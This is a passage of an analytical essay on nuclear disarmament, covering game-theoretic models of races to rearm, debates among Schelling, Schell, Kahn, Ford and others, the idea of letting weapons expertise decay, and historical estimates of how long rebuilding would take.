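On these numbers, A prefers to hold back if B does. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is at least 6/7, or about 86%. Two governments that both want to keep the treaty will therefore both race if each sees a 20% chance that the other will.

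Each side's doubts can increase the other's. In his 1958 essay "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", Schelling imagined confronting an armed burglar who would be glad to leave. As Prospect's *The last nuclear weapons treaty between the US and Russia* recounts, Schelling would have preferred that too, but he doubted that the burglar would know it. The burglar might also think that Schelling thought the burglar wanted to shoot, and so on. In the game, A may start out 90% confident in B. If A then learns that B doubts A, A has to lower its estimate, and a small drop is enough to make racing the better choice.

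The threshold for *p* depends on two quantities. The gain from holding back when the rival also holds back, *G*, is 4 − 3 = 1. The loss from holding back when the rival races, *L*, is −2 − (−8) = 6. The threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*) = 6/7, which is high because the loss is six times the gain.

Now suppose that both states have protected their weapons factories, so that a state that starts late can still finish. The payoff from being caught out rises from −8 to −3, *L* falls to 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2. A can hold back even if it thinks there is a 40% chance that B is racing. Schelling described the same benefit for missiles that can survive an attack. Their owner can wait when the evidence is ambiguous, and an enemy that knows this can wait too. In roughly the world that Schell had in mind, coming second would be no worse than racing together, so *L* would be zero and holding back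 would always be safe.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever B does, since 5 is more than 4 and −2 is more than −8. Trust no longer helps, and protected factories don't help either, because −2 is also more than −3. The 5 represents a government that wants something it could win with a brief monopoly, such as a neighbour's territory.

A government with no such ambitions can end up in the same position if it is losing a conventional war. Mutual restraint then means defeat, so its value to that government might fall from 4 to 1, below the original 3 for racing alone. Schelling asked whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons, and he found war more worrying than anything else in a disarmed world. The game supports that ranking, because two frightened governments in a crisis may be able to reassure each other, but reassurance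 doesn't help a government that is about to be conquered.

More states make trust harder to sustain. If A has four rivals and each has an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 81%, which is below the 6/7 that A needs. The American defence analyst Brad Roberts, whom Ford cites, warned of "wildfire" proliferation, in which countries see others preparing to rebuild and begin preparing too. Schell had expected the nuclear balance at zero to be less complex than the Cold War's, but Ford thought this unlikely because each state would have to worry about how quickly many rivals could rebuild, singly and perhaps in combination.

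In a real crisis, governments could watch each other, negotiate and change their minds instead of all making a single choice at the same time, and a slower state would suffer less if it saw the race begin. The results of formal arms race models depend on details like these. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which some disarming races led to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique published in 1986, showed that their results depended on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. Most of the critique's alternative models suggested that arms races were unlikely to bring a stable peace, but they did not support a simple conclusion about disarmament.

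### Whether the winner would use its lead

The −8 in the game is justified only if being second is a disaster, which depends on what the winner does. Herman Kahn was pessimistic about what would happen if a disarmament agreement broke down and one side got well ahead. He wrote in 1960 that this side might feel compelled to "perform a great public service" by stopping the arms race before the balance of terror returned, and the most reliable way to do that would be to stop its opponent.

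Mazarr, who wanted states to keep their weapons in pieces, thought a race would be more stable than this. He considered it "highly unlikely" that states would adopt doctrines of launching weapons as they were reassembled. Ford saw no basis for this confidence. Unless the loser's plants and stored components were invulnerable, the winner might have strong reasons to destroy them while it could. Ford also found it curious that Mazarr relied on official doctrine. People who want to take missiles off high alert argue that a government under enough pressure will launch on warning whatever its stated policy, and the same should apply to a government that is briefly ahead in a race.

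The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme during its own nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, which gives Mazarr some support. But the two countries were not at war, and Schelling's scenario begins with a war. Mazarr's reply also deals only with the use of weapons. The winner of a race to rearm could gain a great deal by threatening to use them, even without a launch doctrine.

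Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and control, had a different reason for optimism. He expected a crisis to begin with a gradual increase in the readiness of some forces. Once on alert, those forces would make the next phase of the race more stable, and further increases in readiness might not be visible. He noted that the Soviet Union had raised the alert level of its nuclear forces in several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing.

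Ford called this an astonishing concession. If weapons on alert would stabilize a race, he argued, then a world with them must be more stable than a world without them, and he asked why anyone should then go to zero. Ford has a point, although Blair could reply that he wanted alert forces only in an emergency and that keeping them permanently has its own dangers. The timing is a more serious problem. A race is most dangerous between the day one side has its first usable weapon and the day the other side has weapons that can survive an attack, and Blair's stabilizing forces would be complete only at the end of that period. Blair did require the inactive weapons to be invulnerable in the meantime, but if a treaty could guarantee that, most of Schelling's case would already fail.

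### Hidden weapons

A state that has secretly kept finished warheads does not have to race to rearm. Kahn thought any agreement on complete disarmament would have to assume such cheating, because each side would hide some weapons or components in case the other had. Like Schelling's racers, these states need not be aggressive, since each may only want to protect itself.

Kahn's more original point was that the same violation matters more as legal arsenals shrink. If two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one has hidden another 20, the balance shifts by 2% and deterrence is largely unaffected. If both are supposed to have none, the same 20 warheads give one country a nuclear monopoly. Kahn concluded that the system could correct a violation only if its military effect was small in percentage terms. No violation is small in those terms when legal arsenals are zero, so complete disarmament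 depends almost entirely on there being no violations, which he thought highly unlikely. Ford makes the same point about verification. When arsenals are large, inspectors need to find only enough illegal weapons to prevent a militarily significant violation, but in a world with no legal weapons, a single hidden one may be significant.

This helps explain why Kahn could praise factories as a deterrent to cheating and still reject abolition. The country he had in mind would have warheads to protect it while the factories worked. In the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, Kahn listed total worldwide disarmament and effective world government among the "nonissues" for nuclear policy.

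The strength of this argument depends on how easily states could hide weapons. Schelling thought that only fear of a whistle-blower could put success in doubt. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, answered that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. Plutonium would fit in a kitchen freezer, but a government would want guards, fences and a team of specialists who knew what to do with it, and inspectors could look for all of these. But the United States and Russia have the largest arsenals and the longest history of preparing to attack each other, and Bollfrass relied on better relations between them to make hiding weapons pointless.

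### Wars that end before the weapons are ready

Political realists believe that states must look after their own security because they can't rely on anyone else to do it. They usually argue that this makes disarmament impossible or unwise. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, observed that virtual abolition relies on the same reasoning, since each state protects itself by being able to rebuild its weapons.

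The influential realist Kenneth Waltz was not persuaded. Playing on Schell's slogan, he wrote that factories cannot deter other factories from producing their goods. Only the products can deter, so factory deterrence is "one step removed". This objection proves little, because ordinary deterrence also relies on a future event, retaliation, and an attacker might likewise fear the weapons that a factory will make next month. Whether factory deterrence works depends on whether the factory will survive long enough to make those weapons and whether they will arrive in time.

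Waltz's other example, which addresses the second problem, is the "Hamburg grab" that strategists worried about during the Cold War. An aggressor seizes a city before its opponents can mobilise, then dares them to start a nuclear war to get it back. The victim's threat is hard to believe, because the war would do far more harm than losing the city. Ford notes that nuclear deterrence is generally weak against small attacks, and NATO had thousands of warheads when its planners worried about Hamburg. In a world without finished weapons, however, the aggressor doesn't even run the risk that a frightened commander will use one during the fighting.

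Experts at the American weapons laboratories described a broader version of this worry to Ford, in which an aggressor plans a war to end before the victim can rebuild its weapons. If rebuilding takes a month, the threat to rebuild offers little protection against a two-week war. The victim's conventional forces would have to hold out for the month. Otherwise, once its new weapons were ready, the victim would have to threaten nuclear war to reverse a conquest, and by then the aggressor might have nuclear weapons too.

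Countries with weak conventional forces would feel the most pressure to rearm. Ford points out that weaponless deterrence assumes that states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. A country may also want them for protection against a neighbour's larger army. The threat that others will rearm in response would do little to deter such a country. If it faces conquest, it might prefer a return to the balance of terror over staying disarmed.

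The same delay would trouble allies. Waltz argued that many people had doubted American promises to defend other countries even when the United States had thousands of warheads, and that a promise backed by factories would "find no credit abroad". But Drell and Jeanloz thought that countries unable to rebuild could ally with former nuclear powers, and that the arrangement would be plausible and effective.

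### Whether governments would be in such a hurry

Bollfrass thought that Schelling had overestimated the bomb. Drawing on the work of Ward Wilson, he argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured the Confederate capital, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies were surrounded. A handful of nuclear weapons would not be particularly effective against armies. Bollfrass concluded that a government would weigh the advantages and disadvantages before rearming, and could resist the urge to strike first.

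Japan's surrender in August 1945 is an obvious difficulty for Bollfrass's claim that a few nuclear weapons cannot decide a war, although historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to it. The claim also creates a problem for other supporters of abolition, because it implies that the prospect of a victim building a few weapons cannot do much to prevent a war. Schell can accept this, since weapons that cannot decide a war hardly need to be deterred. O'Hanlon would find it harder to accept, because he wanted states to be able to rebuild in response to tank armies and germ weapons. Schelling's argument also requires less than Bollfrass supposes, since a few bombs that cannot defeat an army may still be able to wreck two or three weapons plants.

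Bollfrass's better argument was that governments that still expected to fight each other would not have given up their last weapons. Disarmament on this scale would already have required better relations between the United States and Russia, a more stable European security system, and strong arrangements for enforcing the treaty. Schelling imagined a world without the weapons but with today's rivalries, which would probably have prevented governments from agreeing to disarm. This argument is good for the first years after abolition but weaker for later decades, because relations can deteriorate while a treaty of unlimited duration is still in force.

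It is also unclear whether enforcement would prevent rearmament. Bollfrass expected a swift conventional response to any violation. In 1966 Schelling had considered an international force with its own nuclear weapons and concluded that its hardest problem would be stopping a major country from rearming, because nobody would believe its threat to use those weapons. The RAND analysts of 1993, whom Ford cites, could imagine allied forces quickly destroying a new arsenal in a state like North Korea, but could not easily imagine this in China or Russia.

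Some writers are reassured by the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which has survived without a constant arms race even though many countries have the technology to make germ weapons. Ford replies that the convention has no system of verification or enforcement, that some members have kept secret weapons programmes, and that no nuclear power would disarm on such terms. The example still suggests that widespread capability doesn't automatically lead to a race. But biological weapons have never given one side in a war the kind of monopoly that Schelling feared, so states may have had less reason to race.

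Schelling's picture leaves out the possibility that governments might be too slow to rearm. To respond in time, leaders have to recognise a threat before it is obvious and then act on it. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, wondered what American president would restart weapons production if doing so could set off nuclear programmes around the world. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, thought that leaders would avoid finding violations. He recalled that Allied inspectors had ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, and that American officials in the 1990s had ignored Chinese transfers of weapons technology.

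Reluctance to rearm would make a race over a false alarm less likely, but it would also prolong a real cheat's monopoly on nuclear weapons. A disarmed world could therefore be calmer than Schelling expected and still fail to deter cheating. Rehearsals would not entirely solve this problem. Engineers and officers would need regular practice to rebuild weapons quickly and safely, but Ford warned that other countries might mistake a drill for actual rearmament, particularly during a crisis.

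### Nervous compared with what

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press titled their chapter in the collection *Nuclear Disarmament* "Why Nuclear Disarmament and Strategic Stability Are Incompatible". Some supporters of disarmament accept part of that conclusion. A commentator in Foreign Policy In Focus wrote that giving up the weapons and keeping only the knowledge might increase the risk of nuclear war, but also that the balance of power deterrence is supposed to provide is an illusion.

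Schelling compared the nervous world with the world of 2009, which he thought was working rather well. He counted some eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. He saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers, and he did not want to trade this "nuclear quiet" for a world in which a race to rebuild could preoccupy every former nuclear state. This part of his case has held up least well, as Prospect has since described the last nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and Russia as about to fall. Ford, who was at least as sceptical of weaponless deterrence, warned in 2010 that today's nuclear balance might not last. He thought that critics should compare weaponless deterrence with the real alternatives, and that it might be the "least worst" option for former nuclear powers in a disarmed world.

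Schelling suggested one way a race might end well. The rivals could negotiate a crash "rearmament agreement" to build small arsenals, just large enough to deter, and the inspectors who had verified disarmament would check the numbers. He thought this "just might" be possible. If this is the best outcome, readers may wonder why the states should not keep those small arsenals from the start. Schelling favoured deep cuts that stopped short of zero, so he presumably wanted to raise that question.

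The case for keeping a few nuclear weapons has to consider how many people a nuclear war would kill as well as how likely one is, because the choice between a few weapons and none depends on the product of the two. A nuclear war in a disarmed world would begin with a few weapons, whereas one between the countries with the largest arsenals today could begin with hundreds or thousands. If disarmament made nuclear war five times as likely but each war killed a tenth as many people, the expected number of deaths would fall by half. These figures are also invented, and the death toll would be higher if countries kept building weapons during the war. Schelling argued mainly about how likely such a war would be, and Bollfrass replied that disarmament would rid the world of a potentially catastrophic risk, but neither estimated both the likelihood and the death toll.

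## The case for letting weapons expertise decay

Schell and Schelling disagreed about what disarmed states would do with their ability to rebuild nuclear weapons, but neither expected states to lose it. Other writers think losing it should be the aim. If a race to rearm is dangerous because it could be over in weeks, slowing rebuilding to years might make a disarmed world safer. A treaty would then close the factories, get rid of the fissile material and let the workers retire without replacing them.

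The idea that retiring workers would take a weapons capability with them comes mainly from MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge, which they published in a 1995 journal article and summarised for The Independent. A later generation of engineers could recover the skill, but they would have to reinvent it. Perkovich and Acton compare them to archaeologists who have to work out forgotten medieval building techniques.

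### From forgetting to stability

Letting weapons expertise decay improves security only if the resulting delay in rearming changes how governments behave. Most of the argument that it would comes from Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), who wrote *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* for the Swiss government at VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification. They treat irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty, since any state with enough determination and money can eventually rearm. At the high end, rearming would be expensive, slow and probably visible early enough for other countries to act. They thought the most important benefit might be predictability, because governments could estimate how long a rival would need to build and deploy a given number of weapons.

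A country that could rebuild nuclear weapons in three months might finish before intelligence agencies agreed on what they had seen. If rebuilding took two years, it would require more construction, purchases and recruits, and there would be more time for inspectors to notice something or for a worker to talk. Once other governments knew, they could negotiate, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, bomb the plants with conventional weapons before the violator had nuclear weapons to threaten them with.

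A long delay would also make it pointless to start rebuilding during a crisis. The crisis of 1914 became a general war in about five weeks. A government that could have built a bomb in three weeks would have been tempted to try, but one that needed two years could not have finished in time. This is the best part of the argument, because it works even if nobody detects the rebuilding or responds to it. It is weaker for a war as long as the one that began in 1939, which would leave time to rebuild.

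Negotiators have already tried to gain time in this way. North Korea agreed to disable plants at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, through steps meant to delay a restart by about a year. Cliff and colleagues considered this hardly irreversible, but the argument from predictability requires only a delay of known length.

### What a virtual arsenal keeps alive

In his reply to Perkovich and Acton, Müller called virtual arsenals a "bad idea" as a fixed end state, partly because of how they would make governments think. A country that stays ready to rebuild must go on believing that nuclear war is possible at any time. Müller wanted the great powers to form a "security community", in which they look after world security together and regard war with each other as unthinkable, and he expected virtual arsenals to prevent this. Each state would guard against cheating by others by moving a little closer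 to usable weapons, and its rivals would do the same. If one suspected that another was nearly finished, the risk of a first strike might be greater than it ever was in the Cold War.

Virtual arsenals also need technical experts to staff them, and Müller did not expect these experts to be disinterested. He predicted that they would ask for more resources, push to keep the capability closer to use, and probably favour a return to real weapons.

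American politics in the 1990s gives this prediction some support. Ritchie describes how the weapons complex shrank after the Cold War and nuclear careers lost prestige, until critics complained of "erosion by design" and Congress ordered studies of how to recruit and keep weapons experts. When President Clinton asked the Senate to ratify a ban on nuclear tests, he promised modern laboratories, a large programme to maintain warheads without testing, and to keep the ability to resume tests, which the country has since struggled to preserve. The Senate rejected the treaty anyway. But the United States was keeping its arsenal, so officials had good reasons to worry about lost skills. The episode shows that a weapons complex can attract powerful defenders, but it doesn't prove that they would prevail in a country that had decided to disarm.

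Müller had a more general reason for not fixing the last stage in advance. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit foreign observers to its military manoeuvres, experts recognised an important change, but none predicted that the process would end in German unification. Müller thought disarmament might likewise remove the fears that make virtual arsenals attractive today. This is a fair argument against building those fears into a permanent treaty, but it also applies to committing now to let expertise decay, because nobody can know whether the great powers will trust each other enough in forty years to let their last weapons engineers retire.

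### Irreversibility as a goal

Diplomats call this aim irreversibility. The word does not appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. According to a United Nations conference paper, the treaty's members first included it in an agreed final document in 2000, as one of 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 goes further. It requires nuclear-armed states that join to eliminate their weapons programmes irreversibly, which includes either eliminating all related facilities or permanently ending their military use.

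Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, found broad agreement among experts that no disarmament can be irreversible in a purely technical sense. The experts agreed less on what "irreversible" should mean instead. In 1994 an American-Russian working group had used the word narrowly, to mean ensuring that fissile material declared surplus did not go into new weapons. A discussion paper from an international partnership on verification later proposed four tests based on the cost of rebuilding, its difficulty, the time it would take, and the likelihood that others would detect it. The last two matter most for stability. A rich country may not care about the cost, but it can't easily use money to speed up rebuilding, which becomes harder to keep secret the longer it takes.

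Some people think the goal of irreversibility is a distraction. In New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford complained that it had acquired an almost "totemic importance" among supporters of disarmament. He answered Isaiah's prophecy that swords would be beaten into ploughshares by citing Joel, who told people to do the reverse. Even supporters have lowered their expectations. According to British Pugwash's *Pugwash Meeting on Irreversibility in the Nuclear Domain*, participants accepted that resilience could be a more realistic objective than absolute irreversibility.

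Letting expertise decay also poses a political difficulty, which the researchers Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams call the "irreversibility paradox". The harder a treaty is to reverse, the more it reassures those who join, but the less willing governments are to join it. States usually insist on a right to withdraw, and Clinton's promise to stay ready to test served a similar purpose. O'Hanlon's right to rearm would make abolition easier to accept for the same reason. A treaty designed to make states forget how to build weapons would gradually take away the option to reverse course, which governments had asked for as reassurance.

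### People, records and plants

After a country had dismantled its warheads, levelled its factories and put its fissile material under inspection, the people who had made the bombs would still know how to make them. Perkovich and Acton point out that a government can't destroy this knowledge without gross violations of human rights, so it would have to manage the people instead. Many scientists would move into civilian research, and inspectors could begin by following what they published, but closer monitoring would conflict with privacy. Perkovich and Acton have no ready answer for the process workers who make the components, who presumably publish nothing. They suggest making it an international crime to help a state acquire nuclear weapons, and obliging citizens to report violations. This duty would work best where people can safely inform on their own government, so it might reveal more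 about open countries than closed ones.

They were less worried about documents. No inspector could prove that a state had kept no copies, just as nobody can establish how far the designs sold by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan have spread. But blueprints won't restore the missing skill if it is tacit.

Perkovich and Acton thought that the transition could last as long as the final generation of weapons workers remained alive. After that, the former nuclear powers would find a bomb as hard to build as any other state would. If the youngest worker is 25 when the last warhead goes, and lives to 85, the transition takes 60 years. Governments could shorten it by making no new appointments in the years before disarmament and keeping only enough staff to look after the remaining weapons safely. Stopping recruitment 20 years early would cut the 60 years to 40. (In practice the skill would probably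 be of little use well before then, since a machinist of 80 who last cast plutonium at 45 might not remember much.)

Mayhew and colleagues report that governments have mostly dealt with former weapons workers by finding them other jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid for civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge abroad. South Africa, which gave up its small arsenal, struggled to keep its experts employed. Sixteen of them threatened to sell secrets, and later admitted that they were bluffing to get a better retirement package. New jobs are easier to find if a country keeps a civilian nuclear industry, but working in that industry may also keep some of the old skills in use. The measures that best stop experts from selling their knowledge may therefore also slow its decay.

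South Africa also destroyed its weapons software, which would be much harder to do convincingly today. It closed the facilities, destroyed or converted specialised equipment, and gave international inspectors unprecedented access. By 1995 inspectors had found no sign that its declaration was incomplete or that any of the programme had survived. France declared that it had irreversibly dismantled its Pacific test centre and its plants for making weapons material. It invited inspectors to the test centre, and diplomats, experts and journalists to the plants. When North Korea announced in 2018 that it had destroyed its test site, it admitted only journalists. Outsiders now suspect it of rebuilding the site.

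Cliff and colleagues thought that fissile material mattered more than any of this. They preferred to destroy the material from dismantled warheads, cut other stocks to very low levels or nothing, and close all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones. Without material, even excellent machinists would have nothing to work on. But a state with finished pits (the hollow metal cores of warheads) in storage would need machinists less, because the most difficult pieces would already exist. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal to "stuff" each pit by pushing a steel wire through the small tube that leads into it. Explosives could then no longer compress the core enough to set off a chain reaction, and the owner would have to cut it open and remake it. Stuffing could disable thousands of warheads within weeks. Because remaking the pits would require the old skills, stuffing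 would become more effective as those skills disappeared.

Mayhew and colleagues are cautious about how much forgetting could achieve. The essential ideas are decades old, and a determined state could recreate the rest, though it would take longer and might end up with a cruder weapon. Even a crude weapon could give a state a monopoly if no other state had one. Losing expertise would therefore delay rearmament, but whether the delay makes anyone safer depends partly on which states gain time from it.

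### When both sides slow down

Suppose that soon after disarmament, country A could rebuild a small arsenal in 3 months and its rival, country B, could do so in 4. Several decades later, most of the experts have died, and A would need 24 months and B would need 36.

| | Soon after disarmament | Decades later |
|---|---|---|
| A's rebuilding time | 3 months | 24 months |
| B's rebuilding time | 4 months | 36 months |
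| Warning before A is armed, if B notices at once | 3 months | 24 months |
| A's head start, if both begin together | 1 month | 12 months |

B gets eight times as much warning, but if it fails to stop A, it faces a nuclear monopoly twelve times as long. If A starts in secret and B takes two months to notice and respond, B would have only one month of warning left soon after disarmament, and would then spend three months without weapons facing a nuclear-armed A. Decades later, it would have 22 months of warning, followed by 14 months without weapons.

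Which of these worlds is safer for B depends on what B and its allies can do during the 22 months. Against a small country they could probably do a great deal, from imposing a trade embargo to launching air strikes, and A might never finish rebuilding. Perkovich and Acton expected enforcement to be hardest against powerful states and their friends. If A is a great power whose conventional forces nobody wants to fight, other states may not use the extra time to stop it. Longer rebuilding times therefore help most against the violators that were already easiest to deal with.

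Keeping the two sides level would also be harder. Even if forgetting slowed both countries by the same factor of eight, so that A needed 24 months and B 32, A's head start would grow from one month to eight. To keep it at one month, B would have to rebuild within 25 months, only about 4% longer than A, whereas soon after disarmament B could take a third longer and still be only one month behind.

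Countries are unlikely to lose this expertise at the same rate. Ritchie notes that a state with a mature civilian nuclear industry, or with reactors for its submarines, could reverse disarmament more easily than a state without them. In Britain, civilian and military nuclear work are so entangled that it is hard to say where the weapons complex ends. Mayhew and colleagues add that experiments with conventional explosives preserve much of the skill needed for nuclear tests, so a country with a large conventional weapons programme might also lose its expertise more slowly. Closing every enrichment and reprocessing plant would reduce these differences, but Mayhew and colleagues expect that it would also end nuclear power by cutting off its fuel, and that some countries, including developing ones, would refuse.

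Even if two countries did forget at the same rate, neither could easily be sure of it. Inspectors can confirm that a plant has been filled with concrete, but not whether a retired engineer remembers how to shape an explosive charge. This weakens the predictability that Cliff and colleagues hoped for. A country that rehearses rebuilding knows roughly how long it takes, and its rivals can make a fair guess. After forty years without practice, a country expected to need 24 months might take anywhere from 15 to 40. A nervous government would assume that its rival needs 15 months and that it needs 40 itself, a gap of 25 months between two countries that may be identical.

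Inspections would therefore have to continue long after there seemed to be nothing left to inspect. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a discouraging precedent. Its inspections stopped ten years after the last missiles had gone. Mayhew and colleagues think the lack of inspections left room for suspicions about cheating, which the two countries failed to resolve, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

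### Keeping the skill first and losing it later

This approach conflicts with weaponless deterrence. Under Schell's target of rebuilding in about a month, a country that revealed hidden warheads would have a monopoly for only about that long, but if its victim needed 36 months to rebuild, the monopoly would last three years. Forgetting is a good defence against a government that decides to rearm long after abolition and has to start from scratch, but a poor one against a government that never disarmed. In a 1997 report quoted by Cliff and colleagues, the American National Academy of Sciences noted that virtual arsenals would give states less reason to hide a few warheads as insurance, but warned that legal weapons work would make illegal work harder to detect.

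The two approaches could still be used in sequence, because the dangers they address may come at different times. Hidden warheads would be most dangerous in the first decades after disarmament. Modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half about every twelve years, so a secret stockpile would need fresh tritium and people to maintain it in secret. A simple uranium bomb without tritium would last much longer. During those decades, the other former nuclear powers would still have experienced staff who could rebuild quickly. Perkovich and Acton thought that some ability to rebuild would be inevitable in this period, whether or not a treaty allowed it. A later generation would have less to fear from old warheads and perhaps more from a crisis that turned into a race to rearm, against which a long rebuilding time is better protection.

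Müller would tolerate virtual arsenals for a time if there was a clear plan for building them down. Perkovich and Acton suggested that states might also tolerate them for a limited period if they saw them as one more step towards abolition, like a cut from thousands of warheads to hundreds. Keeping virtual arsenals and then building them down roughly correspond to weak and strong decline, a distinction Ritchie takes from Koretsky's research on how technologies are phased out. In weak decline, a country no longer makes or uses a technology but still has the people, equipment and organisations to do so. In strong decline these have gone too, and anyone who wants the technology back must largely start again.

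The most dangerous period would probably be the transition, when one country might have lost its expertise while its rival still had it. A treaty could lower this risk by lengthening rebuilding times in ways that inspectors can measure. States might first stuff or destroy their remaining pits, then dispose of their fissile material, then close plants in matched pairs, pausing whenever one side's rebuilding time moved too far from the other's. Skills would fade meanwhile, and by the time one country had lost them, a rival that hadn't would have little material and few plants left to use them on. Such a schedule couldn't keep the two sides exactly even, and the people who keep the arsenals would benefit from every pause.

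Perkovich and Acton doubted that weapons establishments, which already have trouble recruiting, could keep a virtual arsenal effective for long in a world that was giving up nuclear weapons. Few ambitious young engineers would want a career practising how to build weapons their government hoped never to make. If so, expertise would decay even in Schell's world, without anyone planning it and faster in some countries than in others.

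## How long it would take to rebuild nuclear weapons

Published estimates of how long a disarmed country would take to rebuild nuclear weapons range from a few days to several decades. Schell hoped it could be done in about a month, while people who want weapons expertise to decay hope it would take years. Some estimates support each hope.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The shortest estimates assume that the parts already exist. Woolsey estimated a few days for India and Pakistan, which had the components and only had to assemble them. Mazarr's virtual arsenals would also be assembled from stored parts.

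Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, estimated in 2009 that any well-industrialised society starting with no weapon parts could have a bomb less than three years after deciding to build one. They expected countries such as Japan to need less time, because their power industries already had reactors that produce plutonium or plants that enrich uranium. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, quotes this estimate as the conventional wisdom and argues that the historical record contradicts it.

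Estimates also differ in how many weapons they count and how well the weapons must work. Reed and Stillman were estimating the time to a first bomb, whereas the RAND analysts had hundreds or even thousands of weapons in mind. A government might accept any device that would probably explode, or insist on a copy of a sophisticated Cold War warhead. One American expert asked Ford whether the task was to rebuild a modern fighter jet or a biplane. Others told him that people who had never built or tested the current American designs might barely be able to reproduce them quickly and reliably.

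Disarmament treaties could leave countries with very different amounts to rebuild. Ritchie considers disarmament under the model convention that Malaysia and Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in 2007 to be among the easier kinds to reverse, because the convention defines disarmament as covering warheads and their components. The 2017 prohibition treaty also covers the factories that make them. A country that had complied with the 2007 convention might rearm in a fraction of the time needed by one that had complied with the 2017 treaty.

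### An illustrative schedule

Suppose a disarmed country decides to rearm. In this invented example, it needs 2 months to recover fissile material from storage, 9 months to recruit and train staff, and 18 months to build a production line. It can do all three at once, but must finish them before it starts 4 months of assembly and checks. The total is the longest of the first three times plus the time for assembly and checks, or 18 + 4 = 22 months.

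| Months needed for | Material | Staff | Production line | Assembly and checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with stored material only | 2 | 9 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Line kept ready | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Line and staff kept ready | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Line and staff kept ready, no material | 36 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 40 |

Keeping the production line ready cuts 15 months from the time needed to prepare it, but the country gets weapons only 9 months sooner because staffing becomes the bottleneck. To cut the total to 7 months, the country must also keep its workers in practice. If it has no fissile material and needs three years to make some, the workers and factory would sit idle for most of that time.

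A government can therefore rebuild quickly only if it maintains its capacity for all of these tasks, so a treaty can delay rebuilding by making just one of them slow. This supports Cliff and colleagues' view that getting rid of fissile material matters more than closing workshops or retiring experts.

Schedules like this one also tend to be optimistic. If each of the three parallel tasks has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is only about 51%. The 22 months is also only the time to the first weapon. If the line then produces two a month, the tenth arrives 26.5 months after the original decision and the hundredth almost six years after it.

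### Countries that started from nothing

The wartime American programme is the usual benchmark, but its length depends on the starting date chosen. Schelling's count of about five years fits Dennis's account that real work began in June 1940, when the engineer Vannevar Bush took charge. President Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941, 45 months before the first test. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* dates the production programme from late 1942, less than three years before the test. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), a paper for the American Air War College, uses a figure of 23 months, which can cover only the later part of the work.

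By any of these counts, a rich country invented the bomb and built an industry to make it within about five years, without knowing at the start that it would work. A former nuclear power would know the bomb works, and would have records and perhaps old plants. But the United States had a war economy and factories that no enemy could reach. Its early output was slow. Dennis notes the United States dropped its first uranium bomb without testing the design, because it could not have produced enough uranium for another before January 1946.

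Copying the American bomb took longer than inventing it. Stalin gave the Soviet programme top priority on 20 August 1945, according to Physics Today. By then his scientists had a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, but they still needed four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, attribute this partly to skills that Soviet engineers had to develop themselves. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, took five years. Buffett, summarising MacKenzie and Spinardi's research, reports that every later national programme took longer than the original.

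These durations are weaker evidence about lost skill than they seem, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build plants to make fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. A disarmed power with plutonium in storage could skip that stage.

Two cases that Dennis describes come closer to showing the effect of skill alone. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. However, Livermore was testing new designs, so repeating an old design would probably be easier than these failures suggest.

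Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build what was in the blueprints. If the reports are true, having both the material and the blueprints doesn't guarantee that a country can build a bomb quickly.

Hymans studied 17 countries that decided to pursue nuclear weapons and measured the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapon if there was no test. All seven programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. The later programmes did worse even though technology had improved and most of the countries already had some experience with reactors.

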